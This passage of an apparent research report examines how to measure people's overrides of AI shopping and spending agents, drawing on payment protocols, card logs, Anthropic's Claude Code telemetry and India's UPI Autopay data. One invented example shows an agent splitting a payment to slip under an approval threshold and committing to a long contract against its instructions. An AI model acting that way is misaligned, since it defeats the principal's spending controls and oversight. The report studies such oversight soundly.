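She refused two baskets, which is 25% of the eight requests she answered, or 20% of the ten she was shown. Counting the two unanswered requests as refusals would raise the rate to 40%. The two refusals are 4% of all 50 baskets, including those the agent never asked about.

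The edit is harder to classify. If she took a bottle of whisky out of basket D, she refused part of what the agent proposed buying, but if she added milk, she was using the agent rather than restraining it. To distinguish these cases, a log has to show the basket before and after the edit.

The median response time for the eight answers is 22.5 seconds, but this mostly describes approvals, which are quick. The two refusals took 40 and 240 seconds, a median of 140, though two cases are far too few to rely on. Counting both unanswered requests as slower than every answer gives a median of 32.5 seconds for all ten requests, without having to guess how long she would have taken. A mean would require an actual time for each unanswered request.

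These times start when the basket appears on her screen, so working out the decision delay would also require the time of the alert.

### What the shop can see

The shop sees much less of this. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is a common set of messages between shopping agents and shops. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built it, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Adyen's *AI agent API integration with ACP*, a payments company's guide, describes how a purchase works:

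1. The agent opens a checkout session with a list of goods. The shop checks its stock and returns a total that includes tax and delivery.
2. If the shopper changes the goods, the address or the delivery option, the agent updates the session and shows her the new total.
3. The agent's company obtains a single-use payment token.
4. The agent submits the token, and the payment provider requests authorisation for the payment.

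A sample payment token in SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a software kit for shops, allows one payment of up to €20 to one merchant, in one checkout session, before an expiry date. None of these limits specifies the goods, and the contents of a session can change, so an approval log should store the basket the shopper saw as well as the session number.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle* assigns each session one of five states. None of them indicates that a person is looking at the basket, so the shop has to guess what happened on the user's screen.

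| What happened on the parent's screen | What the shop's session record may show |
|---|---|
| The basket appeared | "Ready for payment", which is also the state before anybody has asked her |
| She edited the basket | An update, which could also be a new address or a discount code |
| She approved and the payment passed | "In progress", then "completed" |
| She approved and the payment failed | "In progress", then "ready for payment" again |
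| She refused or abandoned the basket | "Canceled", if the agent reports it or the session expires |
| The request timed out | "Canceled", once the session ends |

OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* lists four states and omits "in progress", so anyone combining records from several shops would need to check which version each shop uses.

The "canceled" state covers sessions that someone ended and sessions that expired. Adyen asks agent companies to send a cancellation when the shopper abandons the checkout or the agent cannot proceed, but does not require it. The example cancellation in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout*, which documents an older version, gives no reason. A shop's cancellation rate therefore mixes refusals with lost interest and technical faults.

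Price comparison could inflate the rate further. To compare full prices, including delivery, at three supermarkets, an agent can open a session at each, buy from the cheapest and cancel the other two. Two-thirds of its sessions would then end in cancellation, although nobody had refused anything.

### Which products are running

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, the best-known use of ACP, in September 2025 to let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and closed it in March 2026. Roughly 30 merchants ever went live, according to *ACP*, a page by the website-testing company Lumar that cites the research firm Forrester. Shopify's president said on 3 March that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

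The protocol itself survives, though it is hard to tell how many shops use it. Forkast reports that Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, introduced in January 2026, uses ACP. In November 2026, Lumar described ACP as receding. Its search in October had found no shops publishing the file that would tell agents they support ACP. That file is part of a proposal, however, so shops could be using ACP without it.

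OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its "dots" agents buy things on other companies' websites. Constantin (2026) describes the procedure in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token, and each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

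For now, Wallet is available only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so Wallet's first users are a small and probably unusual group.

None of these companies appears to have published refusal or cancellation figures for agent purchases. *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), from the newsletter Shopifreaks, comes closest. It put Instant Checkout's conversion rate below 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%. Even if that figure is accurate, it measures how few people completed a purchase, and many of the others may only have been browsing.

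If OpenAI published refusals from Wallet, the share of baskets refused would give a rough idea of how often the agent proposes something unwanted, provided users read what they approve. These refusals would not be overrides, because the user grants no mandate in advance. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Refusals of purchases within those limits would be overrides, but the agent would have less reason to ask for approval.

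### The log thins out as agents ask less

If the parent's mandate had required approval only above $150, the agent would have asked about baskets D, G and I out of the ten. It would have bought basket E for $130 without asking, although she would have refused it. The log would contain one refusal instead of two, but the refusal rate among answered requests would rise from 25% to 50%, even though the agent's choices and the parent's preferences had not changed.

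Without an approval rule, the log would be empty. Only receipts, returns and later changes to the mandate would hint at what she thought of the purchases.

Shops can have the opposite effect by requiring confirmations that the principal never asked for. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), another standard for agent purchases, lets the shop set the status of a checkout. One status in UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026) requires the agent to send the buyer to a web page to continue. If a supermarket started doing this for every basket that contains alcohol, the parent would receive more requests and might refuse more of them, even though the agent had not become worse.

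The agent's provider may also not see the user's answer when she gives it on another company's website. A ChatGPT app from the cryptocurrency company MoonPay fills in the order, but the user confirms it on MoonPay's website, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats*. If she closes that page without buying, ChatGPT's log may end with her click on the link.

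Purchases can also fail after the principal has approved them. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports that OpenAI warns fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases, which may then be declined or cancelled. Some merchants also reject agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines said in November it would block them from booking tickets. A useful log would therefore record who ended each purchase as well as how it ended.

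### Company cards keep a history of limits

A company that lets agents buy advertising or software can give each agent its own card number, with a per-purchase limit or a monthly budget. It can send larger purchases to an approval queue, where a manager accepts or rejects them. Finance staff can freeze the card or change its limits from an administrator's page.

If that page keeps a full history, it supplies the dated changes that the card and token records described earlier may lack. Here is an invented month for a marketing agent's card:

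| Date and time | Entry | Who acted | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov, 09:00 | New card: $2,000 a month, approval needed above $300 | Finance | Original limits, not an override |
| 12 Nov, 15:05 | Rejected a $450 purchase | Marketing manager | Refusal |
| 16 Nov, 11:30 | Rejected a request to raise the budget to $2,500 | Finance | Not an override |
| 18 Nov, 10:12 | Cut the monthly budget to $1,200 | Finance | Cap |
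| 20 Nov, 17:30 | Froze the card | Finance | Pause |
| 23 Nov, 09:05 | Unfroze the card | Finance | End of a pause lasting 63 hours 35 minutes |
| 1 Dec, 00:00 | Refilled the budget | Software | Not an override |

Three of the seven entries are overrides. The two rejections may look identical in an approval queue, but only the first is an override, because the manager refused a purchase that the agent's budget could cover. In the second, finance declined to give the agent more authority. Counting every rejection as an override would overstate how often people override agents, especially in a company whose agents often ask for more money.

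The card's payment history can also bound the effect delay. Suppose a payment goes through at 17:31 on 20 November, one minute after finance orders the freeze, and the bank declines the next attempt at 17:34 because the card is frozen. The freeze therefore took effect between one and four minutes after the order. If the agent had attempted no payments all weekend, the log would show when finance ordered the freeze but not when the freeze took effect.

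Administrator logs may be the cleanest available record of caps and pauses, because monthly budgets give people a reason to change a mandate instead of waiting for it to expire, and companies need to know who changed a limit when they check their accounts. The logs omit the notice delay, which can't be measured unless the company also stores the alert or invoice that prompted the change.

Routine administration can distort the counts. If finance cuts the budgets of 200 agent cards by 10% in one afternoon, the log will show 200 caps, even though they came from one decision that may have nothing to do with how the agents behaved. Counting decisions as well as affected cards would make such cases visible. Similarly, closing a card at the end of a project ends the agent's authority but doesn't imply that anything went wrong.

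These logs are a poor guide to households. A company may pay someone to review spending and require a decision within a day, whereas a parent checks her phone when she has time. Because the money belongs to the company, the reviewer may also be more patient with small mistakes, or stricter if an auditor will see them. Logs from one card provider may not represent companies in general either, since its customers may be unusually small or keen on new software.

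Card issuers' apps may offer a closer equivalent for households. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes an American Express system that lets cardholders use the company's app to authorise and manage particular agents and review outstanding purchase intentions. American Express both issues these cards and runs their network, so it could match a change in an agent's authority with the agent's next attempt to pay. An American Express executive quoted by Pogorelec says ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to connect to this system.

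### An agent can obey the card limit and still exceed its authority

A card limit enforces only some of a company's spending rules. Suppose a marketing agent may buy photographs and advertising, must ask before spending more than $300 on one purchase, and may not sign contracts longer than a month. It subscribes to a design program at $95 a month with a 12-month commitment. The company now owes $1,140, but the card system records an ordinary $95 payment. The next day the agent splits a $540 advertising order into two $270 payments, and neither reaches the approval queue.

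The card system would let all three payments through. Finance staff who watch only the card might have no reason to intervene, so the log would contain no overrides even though the agent had broken its instructions twice. If they found the subscription and froze the card, the monthly payments might stop while the company still owed the rest of the contract.

To find out how often this happens, an auditor would have to compare a sample of card payments with the agent's written instructions, its orders and any contracts it signed. Matching the breaches to the administrator's log would then show what share led to a cap, a pause or a revocation, and how long each response took.

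## Usage data from the companies that run agents

A company that runs an agent may know what the principal asked for, whether she was watching, and when she pressed "stop", details that banks and shops usually lack. The product records them automatically in its usage data, or *telemetry*. There is no published telemetry on overrides of spending, so the closest precedent is a study of how people supervise Anthropic's AI model, Claude, mostly while it writes software.

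### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic runs the whole product, so it can follow a session from the first request to the last. The second is Anthropic's public API, which thousands of other companies use to build Claude into their own software. For the API, Anthropic analysed individual *tool calls*, which are requests by the model to take an action such as running a search or sending an email.

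| Source | Sample | What Anthropic measured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025 | Automatic approvals and interruptions, by experience |
| Claude Code | 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns | Why people, or Claude itself, stopped the work |
| Claude Code | 500,000 sessions | Interruptions and questions, by difficulty of the task |
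| Public API | 998,481 tool calls | Risk, autonomy, human involvement and reversibility |

A *turn* runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

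Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt later, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If this explanation is right, people who approve fewer actions have not given up control.

Anthropic concedes that other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering that they can turn it on. The user base also doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and newcomers can lower the overall share of automatic approval even while every individual is granting more of it. The most experienced users are unusual too. Nobody in the sample had been a customer for more than about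 five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged around five a day.

Anthropic's records could help show why experienced users interrupt agents more often. If they interrupt more even on equally difficult tasks, harder work is not the whole reason. If they interrupt just as often in sessions where they still approve every step, automatic approval is not the reason. Adding each user's refusals at approval prompts to their interruptions would also help, because a newcomer may refuse at a prompt where an experienced user would interrupt.

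The choice of denominator also matters. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A reader would conclude from that figure alone that people were stepping in less, but from the per-turn rate among customers alone that experience makes people step in more.

### Many interruptions do not correct a mistake

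Anthropic had Claude examine the sampled interruptions and group the reasons for them. The shopping examples in the table are invented.

| Why people interrupted | Share | A shopping equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | "We need lactose-free milk" |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | The agent has compared butter prices for ten minutes |
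| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | The parent has seen the price and will buy it on her way home |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | She would rather press "pay" herself |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | Guests are coming to dinner |

These reasons account for 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic's list is not exhaustive. The last three, 19% in total, involve no fault by the agent. The largest group includes both corrections of Claude's mistakes and facts that the user had left out. Many of these interruptions belong in *o*, the overrides made for reasons other than an error, in the override rate formula *r* = *e* × *d* + *o*. A provider that counted every "stop" as a caught mistake would overstate how often the agent errs and how vigilant the principal is.

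Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) and less often to get approval (11%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can reduce overrides, because an agent that asks which milk to buy gives the parent less reason to stop it.

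### Tool calls analysed one at a time

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a customer's own software may send actions to a human reviewer without Anthropic knowing, so the true share of actions that people review could also be higher.

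Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but most of what an agent does is preparation. If a shopping agent makes 124 calls in each session to search, compare and fill a basket, and one more to buy non-returnable goods, 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, even though every session ends in an irreversible purchase. Agents that make many calls also count for more, because Anthropic sampled individual calls. For spending, a rate per purchase or per dollar would be more informative.

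A model provider may also learn little about a payment from its API data. The groups of calls that scored highest for autonomy included agents executing cryptocurrency trades for profit, but Anthropic cannot determine whether such trades really took place, because the customer may have been running a simulation. It also cannot reliably link separate calls into one session. Another company might build a shopping assistant on Claude. If a user revoked the assistant's authority in that company's app, Anthropic would stop receiving calls for her, just as it would if she had finished shopping.

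### Approval by habit

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The high rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they are willing to say no when considering the work as a whole. But the two rates don't measure the same thing, because a person may reject a plan in order to improve it.

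Anthropic tested people's attention to the prompts more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

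This is a fairly direct measurement of *d*, the detection share, for one kind of prompt. It may be too low for household spending, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Other designs give quite different results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt in a human-in-the-loop condition, and 66.8% when they had written their own permission policies. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that whatever still reaches them is fine. If so, a parent who has listed the permitted supermarkets might check the basket less closely.

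The approval rate is hard to compare over time because users may have changed which actions produce a prompt. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%, so a rise to 97% would mean that refusals had more than halved, from 7% of prompts to 3%. But by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

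### A new default breaks the series

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans ran in "auto mode" by default. An automatic check now decides whether an action may go ahead, and people see far fewer approval prompts. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. In the trial with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so the change may well have made users safer. In a blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmations do not produce safe behavior, but wanted more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that it had stopped attacks that hijack an agent through text it reads.

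However, the change is a serious problem for anyone counting refusals. An invented product might have 1,000 users whose agents each attempt 100 actions a month. 900 users have never touched the settings and refuse 2% of the prompts they see. The other 100 have set the product to ask every time, and they refuse 12%. The company then makes automatic approval the default, which affects only the 900.

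| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Actions attempted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompts shown to people | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Refusals | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| **Refusals per 100 prompts** | 3 | 12 |
| **Refusals per 100 actions** | 3 | 1.2 |

Refusals per prompt have quadrupled while refusals per action have fallen by 60%, even though neither the agents nor people's wish for control has changed. A newspaper could use the first figure to report a sharp rise in opposition to AI agents, or the second to report a sharp rise in trust.

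Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, reports that the automatic check blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Like a bank's fraud declines, these blocks are not overrides, even if they are logged as "denied". Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The approval prompts that follow come from sessions with unusual trouble, so people may refuse more of them.

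A provider that changes its default approval mode could keep its data comparable over time by recording which mode applied to each action and whether the user or the company chose it. It could also leave a small random share of new customers on the old default for a few months. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the change in the data came from the new default. Providers of spending agents will need such records if products like ChatGPT Wallet stop asking for approval before every purchase.

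### What other providers have published

Approval rates from different programming agents are not directly comparable. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code's default mode asked for approval of every action, whereas OpenAI's Codex let actions run inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asked only when an action would reach outside it. People might approve a smaller share of Codex's prompts because they never see the routine ones.

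*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of Codex, focuses on how much work people delegate. It found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Within OpenAI, 28.6% ran five or more at some point in one week in June. Someone supervising five agents can presumably give less attention to each, so it would help if providers of spending agents recorded how many were running when an alert arrived.

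To calculate how long agents worked, Johnston and colleagues removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, which were often periods when the agent was waiting for the user. This is reasonable for measuring the agent's work, but it removes much of the data needed to study human response times. If an agent asked the parent at 09:00 to approve a basket and she answered at 14:00, those five hours would be excluded. Anthropic also stops timing a turn when Claude asks a question, so neither study measures how long people take to respond.

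*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent, partial check on Anthropic's figures. It contains almost 18,000 programming sessions from developers who had agreed to log them publicly. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. But Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted. The developers were volunteers and early adopters, and the two studies may also have identified questions differently.

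The more important finding in SWE-chat is that users often objected after the agent had finished. They corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Counting only interruptions would have missed roughly nine-tenths of these objections. Similarly, a shopper might tell an agent "never buy that brand again" after the groceries arrive. That message may not change the mandate, but it is evidence of an unwanted purchase, and the provider already has it in the conversation.

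*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed use of the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. Shopping made up 10% of requests to the agent. The classification has separate labels for searching for a product, adding it to the cart, buying it, and buying or selling stocks. Perplexity could therefore count requests to buy, which would be a useful starting point for the denominator of an override rate. But the labels describe what the user wanted the agent to do, so a purchase the user stopped at the last moment could carry the same label as one that went through.

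In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a later study, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues matched sessions of Perplexity's Computer agent with sessions of its search product that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. Users therefore had about 47 times as long to interrupt Computer, so the two products would look more different if interruptions were counted per session than per minute of work.

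The clearest data on payment tools for agents comes from a government researcher rather than a provider. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tracked 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other software through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers. The number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This shows that many more developers were building ways for agents to pay, but not how many payments the agents made, because the study counts published tools and downloads, and somebody can download a payment tool without ever using it.

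### From programming to spending

A provider of spending agents could adopt much of Anthropic's method by following whole sessions, comparing newcomers with experienced users, and recording why people step in. Anthropic's numbers apply much less well to spending, because they come from one company and software is unusually easy to supervise. A programmer can run the code, see whether it works and often restore the previous version, while a household can't test a non-refundable flight before paying for it. Anthropic expects users to move from approving actions to monitoring them more slowly, or in a different way, where an agent's work is harder to check.

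An interruption also differs from most overrides of spending because it happens while the agent is working and usually requires someone to be watching. The parent who orders groceries from her desk at work is doing something else, and the agent may pay within seconds. By the time she objects, there may be nothing left to interrupt, though she can still cap, pause or revoke the mandate. An interrupted programming agent normally keeps its permissions, and the user can restart it with the next message. Interrupting it is therefore most like refusing a single purchase, so the 5% and 9% figures are very little help in estimating how often households would revoke a mandate.

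Published averages may also hide payment agents altogether. Finance and e-commerce each made up at most a few percent of the API calls in Anthropic's sample, and Anthropic leaves out groups of similar calls from too few customers.

### What a provider would need to record

To measure the three delays, a provider would have to link its own telemetry to alerts and payment results. The table uses the earlier example of the agent that bought forty tins of cat food, and adds the times when the parent opened the alert and the settings page.

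| Event to record | Time | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes through, with the purchase and mandate numbers | 09:00 | Starts the notice delay |
| Alert reaches the parent's phone | 09:02 | Ends the notice delay and starts the decision delay |
| Parent opens the alert | 13:56 | Shows how long it went unread |
| Parent opens the settings page | 13:58 | Shows how long she took to reach the controls |
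| Parent revokes the mandate | 14:00 | Ends the decision delay and starts the effect delay |
| Agent provider blocks new payment requests | 14:01 | Shows the provider's part of the effect delay |
| Bank or wallet confirms that the old authority is dead | 14:05 | Ends the effect delay |

The decision delay was 4 hours 58 minutes, and the alert was unread for 4 hours 54 minutes of it. The parent then took four minutes to read it, find the right page and revoke the mandate. A louder notification would have prevented most of the delay.

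The provider can record most of these times itself, but the last one has to come from the bank or wallet, because a payment token can stay valid after the mandate ends.

The start time is also hard to establish because the log contains hundreds of payments and doesn't show which one the parent objected to. When she revokes the mandate, the app could ask whether a particular purchase prompted her and let her select it. She should also be able to answer that nothing was wrong, since otherwise revoking the mandate for a holiday would look like a reaction to the last payment. Some mistakes don't start with a single payment. If the agent has gradually switched the family to more expensive brands, analysts would need a rule for setting the start time, such as using the first purchase above an agreed price.

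Several other fields would keep the resulting rates interpretable:

- the limits before and after each change, and whether the principal, the provider or software made it;
- the approval mode in force, and who chose it;
- the version of the agent and its model;
- the start and expiry of every mandate, including those that nobody ever overrode.

The last item supplies the denominator and shows where censoring may have hidden an override.

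The provider should also check its labels against records that do not depend on a model's judgment. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's classification of each session with automatic telemetry. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. A spending study could check every session labelled "purchase" for a successful payment, which would also remove the simulated trades that Anthropic could not identify.

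A company that uses spending agents could plausibly hold such records too and match them to its own accounts, much as Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with productivity data from the software platform GitHub. Households are less likely to keep logs, so a provider would probably have to run the analysis for them. Anthropic has piloted such an arrangement, giving outside researchers aggregated results while the conversations stayed on its servers. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, although the company could review their work for privacy, confidential information, potential misuse and accuracy.

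## Records that are already public: India's automatic payments and blockchain wallets

Outsiders can count some payments without any company's permission. The operator of India's main payment system publishes tables on automatic payments that people have authorised in advance, and public blockchains show every transaction. Neither source measures how often people override AI agents. Outsiders can use both to try to estimate a revocation rate, but these attempts go wrong in ways that would also affect agent data.

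### How UPI Autopay works

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), is India's system for instant payments between bank accounts. People use it through apps such as Google Pay and PhonePe, and it handles 20 billion transactions a month, according to Vision IAS's *UPI Autopay Volumes Double on Ease, Enhanced Limit* (2025). UPI Autopay lets a business collect regular payments under a mandate. *Operationalising UPI Autopay Interoperability* (Guru, 2026) reports that it carried nearly 60% of India's recurring payments by late 2025.

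Suppose a woman in Mumbai subscribes to a video service for ₹499 a month.

1. The service sends a request to her payment app. She accepts it and enters her PIN, which creates the mandate.
2. She receives a notice 24 hours before each payment, or *debit*.
3. The service requests the money, and her bank pays without asking her again. For most debits above ₹15,000 (under $200), she would have to enter her PIN each time.
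4. If the debit fails, the service can retry up to three times. Each retry requires a new notice.
5. She can pause the mandate between two dates or cancel it for good. Both require her PIN.

The subscriber overrides an automatic payment when she pauses or cancels the mandate, or declines a debit above ₹15,000. But a mandate can also end without her doing anything. In a circular on pauses and cancellations by merchants, NPCI complains that users get confused when merchants delete mandates without telling them. Google Pay lists executed, expired and revoked mandates under a single "Completed" tab, so the length of that list is a poor measure of how many the user chose to end. A borrower can't cancel a loan mandate in Google Pay and has to ask the lender.

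### One count of cancellations, several rates

In late 2025 NPCI opened a central portal for cancelling mandates. In *UPI Autopay Friction Persists Despite Million-User Exit Rate*, Iyer reports 30,000 cancellations a day through the portal in 2026 and calls this 1% of "total monthly mandate volume". The article appeared on Whalesbook, an investor site that warns some of its content may be AI-generated. NPCI does not appear to have published the figure, so it needs confirmation before use.

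Even if the count is right, the percentage depends on what "mandate volume" means. At 30,000 a day, the portal handles 900,000 cancellations in a 30-day month. That is 1% of 90 million, close to Iyer's estimate of roughly 100 million active mandates. But "volume" in payment statistics usually means transactions. Vision IAS, summarising a newspaper report, gives about 926 million Autopay transactions at the ten largest banks in November 2025. The same cancellations are about 0.1% of that figure.

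The table adds other possible denominators. Those for September 2024 come from adding up the rows in NPCI's *Ecosystem Statistics*.

| Denominator | Size | 900,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Active mandates, 2026 | about 100 million | 0.9% |
| New mandates, September 2024 | about 26 million | 3.5% |
| Debits attempted at 50 banks, September 2024 | about 471 million | 0.2% |
| Autopay transactions at ten banks, November 2025 | about 926 million | 0.1% |
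| All revocations in a month, 2025 | about 20 million | 4.5% |

Most likely, about 1% of active mandates end through the portal each month. People can also cancel in their payment apps, so this is not the override rate for Autopay. Business Standard reported in September 2025 that revocations had reached 20 million a month (the source of the table's last row). If both figures are roughly right, fewer than one in twenty revocations go through the portal, and the monthly revocation rate is closer to 20% of active mandates than to 1%.

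The registration figures give some support to this rate, though it sounds implausibly high. At 26 million new mandates a month, people would create 100 million in less than four months. Either many mandates end quickly, through revocation or expiry, or there are far more than 100 million active ones. It is also unclear how many of the 20 million were overrides. Business Standard linked them to low balances, which could mean that customers cancelled because they were short of money, or that businesses gave up on customers who could not pay.

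Razorpay, an Indian payments company, says close to 18% of active subscribers cancel their mandates, but doesn't say over what period. If the period is a year, the monthly rate is about 1.6%, whereas 18% a month would be near the rate that Business Standard's figure implies. Razorpay published the number while advertising a product that helps businesses keep subscribers, so it had a reason to choose a striking one.

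Iyer concludes from the low rate that most users "remain locked into service agreements by design rather than by preference". The portal figure can't support that, since satisfied subscribers would also rarely cancel, and most unhappy ones may be cancelling elsewhere. Complaints are better evidence of a problem. In February 2026, India's central bank asked NPCI to look into reports of unauthorised debits and of trouble cancelling mandates, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026).

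### Failed debits are not revocations

NPCI's public tables cover the creation of mandates and the debits attempted under them, but have no column for pauses or revocations. Failed debits are a questionable substitute, though there are many of them. At State Bank of India, the largest bank in the tables, customers' accounts received 108.7 million debit requests in September 2024, and only 29% succeeded. *UPI AutoPay's endless woes forcing an industry rethink* (SH, 2025) reports that between 55% and 90% of debits still failed across banks in August 2025.

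SH attributes these failures largely to low balances and incorrect beneficiary details, which don't involve anyone withdrawing permission. The failures are also too numerous to count each one as a revocation. In September 2024, banks recorded about 351 million failed debits, while people created about 26 million mandates. If each failure were a revocation, people would have revoked more than 13 times as many mandates as they created that month.

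Retries account for some of the excess. If the woman in Mumbai has only ₹200 in her account, the video service can try once and then retry three times, producing four failures in a month without any decision by her. In an extreme case, only 0.08% of 5.5 million debits at Paytm Payments Bank succeeded in September. The central bank had barred it from taking new deposits since March 2024, so accounts were running out of money and payments could fail without customers revoking anything.

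The failure rate also differs between NPCI's tables, which cover customers' banks, the banks behind customers' payment apps, and merchants' banks separately. Adding up each table for September 2024 gives the following totals.

| Whose performance the table covers | Debits attempted | Debits approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' banks | 471 million | 120 million | 26% |
| Banks behind customers' apps | 129 million | 121 million | 94% |
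| Banks serving merchants | 121 million | 120 million | 99.9% |

The three tables show nearly the same number of successful debits but very different numbers of failed ones. Presumably the tables for apps and merchants leave out debits that the customer's bank refused, since those failures were not the app's or the merchant's fault. Each table is a sensible way to judge the companies it covers, but to someone studying customers, Autopay could appear to fail three-quarters of the time or almost never, depending on the table.

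Some failed debits follow a revocation. Cancelling a mandate does not cancel the subscription, so a business may keep requesting money from a customer who has withdrawn permission, and Razorpay lists cancelled mandates among the causes of failed debits. NPCI puts every failure without a technical cause, including empty accounts and wrong PINs, into one category, "business decline". A separate code for "mandate revoked" would let outsiders see how often businesses try to collect under revoked mandates. They still could not use it to count revocations, because one revocation might lead to four failed debits, or to none if the business stops requesting money.

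NPCI could easily publish revocations directly, since it already releases monthly figures for each bank. The data company Dataful compiles these figures into long series, including *Year, Month and Bank wise UPI Autopay Registration Statistics*. That series gives total volumes in single registrations until November 2024 and in millions afterwards.

### Timing decisions from the 24-hour notice

With autopay, unlike most agent payments, the principal learns of every payment at a known time before it happens. If the video service is due to take its money at 09:00 on the 10th, the notice should have gone out at 09:00 on the 9th. If the subscriber cancels at 20:00 that day, her decision delay is 11 hours. An analyst could calculate this from the debit and revocation times even if nobody had kept the notice. If the service sent the notice early, the true delay would be longer.

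Some people also cancel for reasons unconnected with the notice. Suppose 100,000 subscribers are due to pay on the 10th, and 50 of them cancel on an ordinary day with no payment approaching. In the 24 hours after the notice, 450 cancel. About 400 of them, or 0.4% of subscribers, are probably responding to the notice. If half of those 400 cancel within three hours of the notice, the median decision delay among people who responded before the debit is three hours.

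That median leaves out subscribers who react only after they are charged, so the analyst should also count extra cancellations over the following week. Others may cancel because they remember the billing date, and would have done so without a notice. Because failed payments are retried, a subscriber with an empty account may receive four notices for one payment, and the analyst has to choose which notice to measure from.

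NPCI could do this calculation if it keeps the time of each revocation. The public cannot, because the published tables contain only monthly totals.

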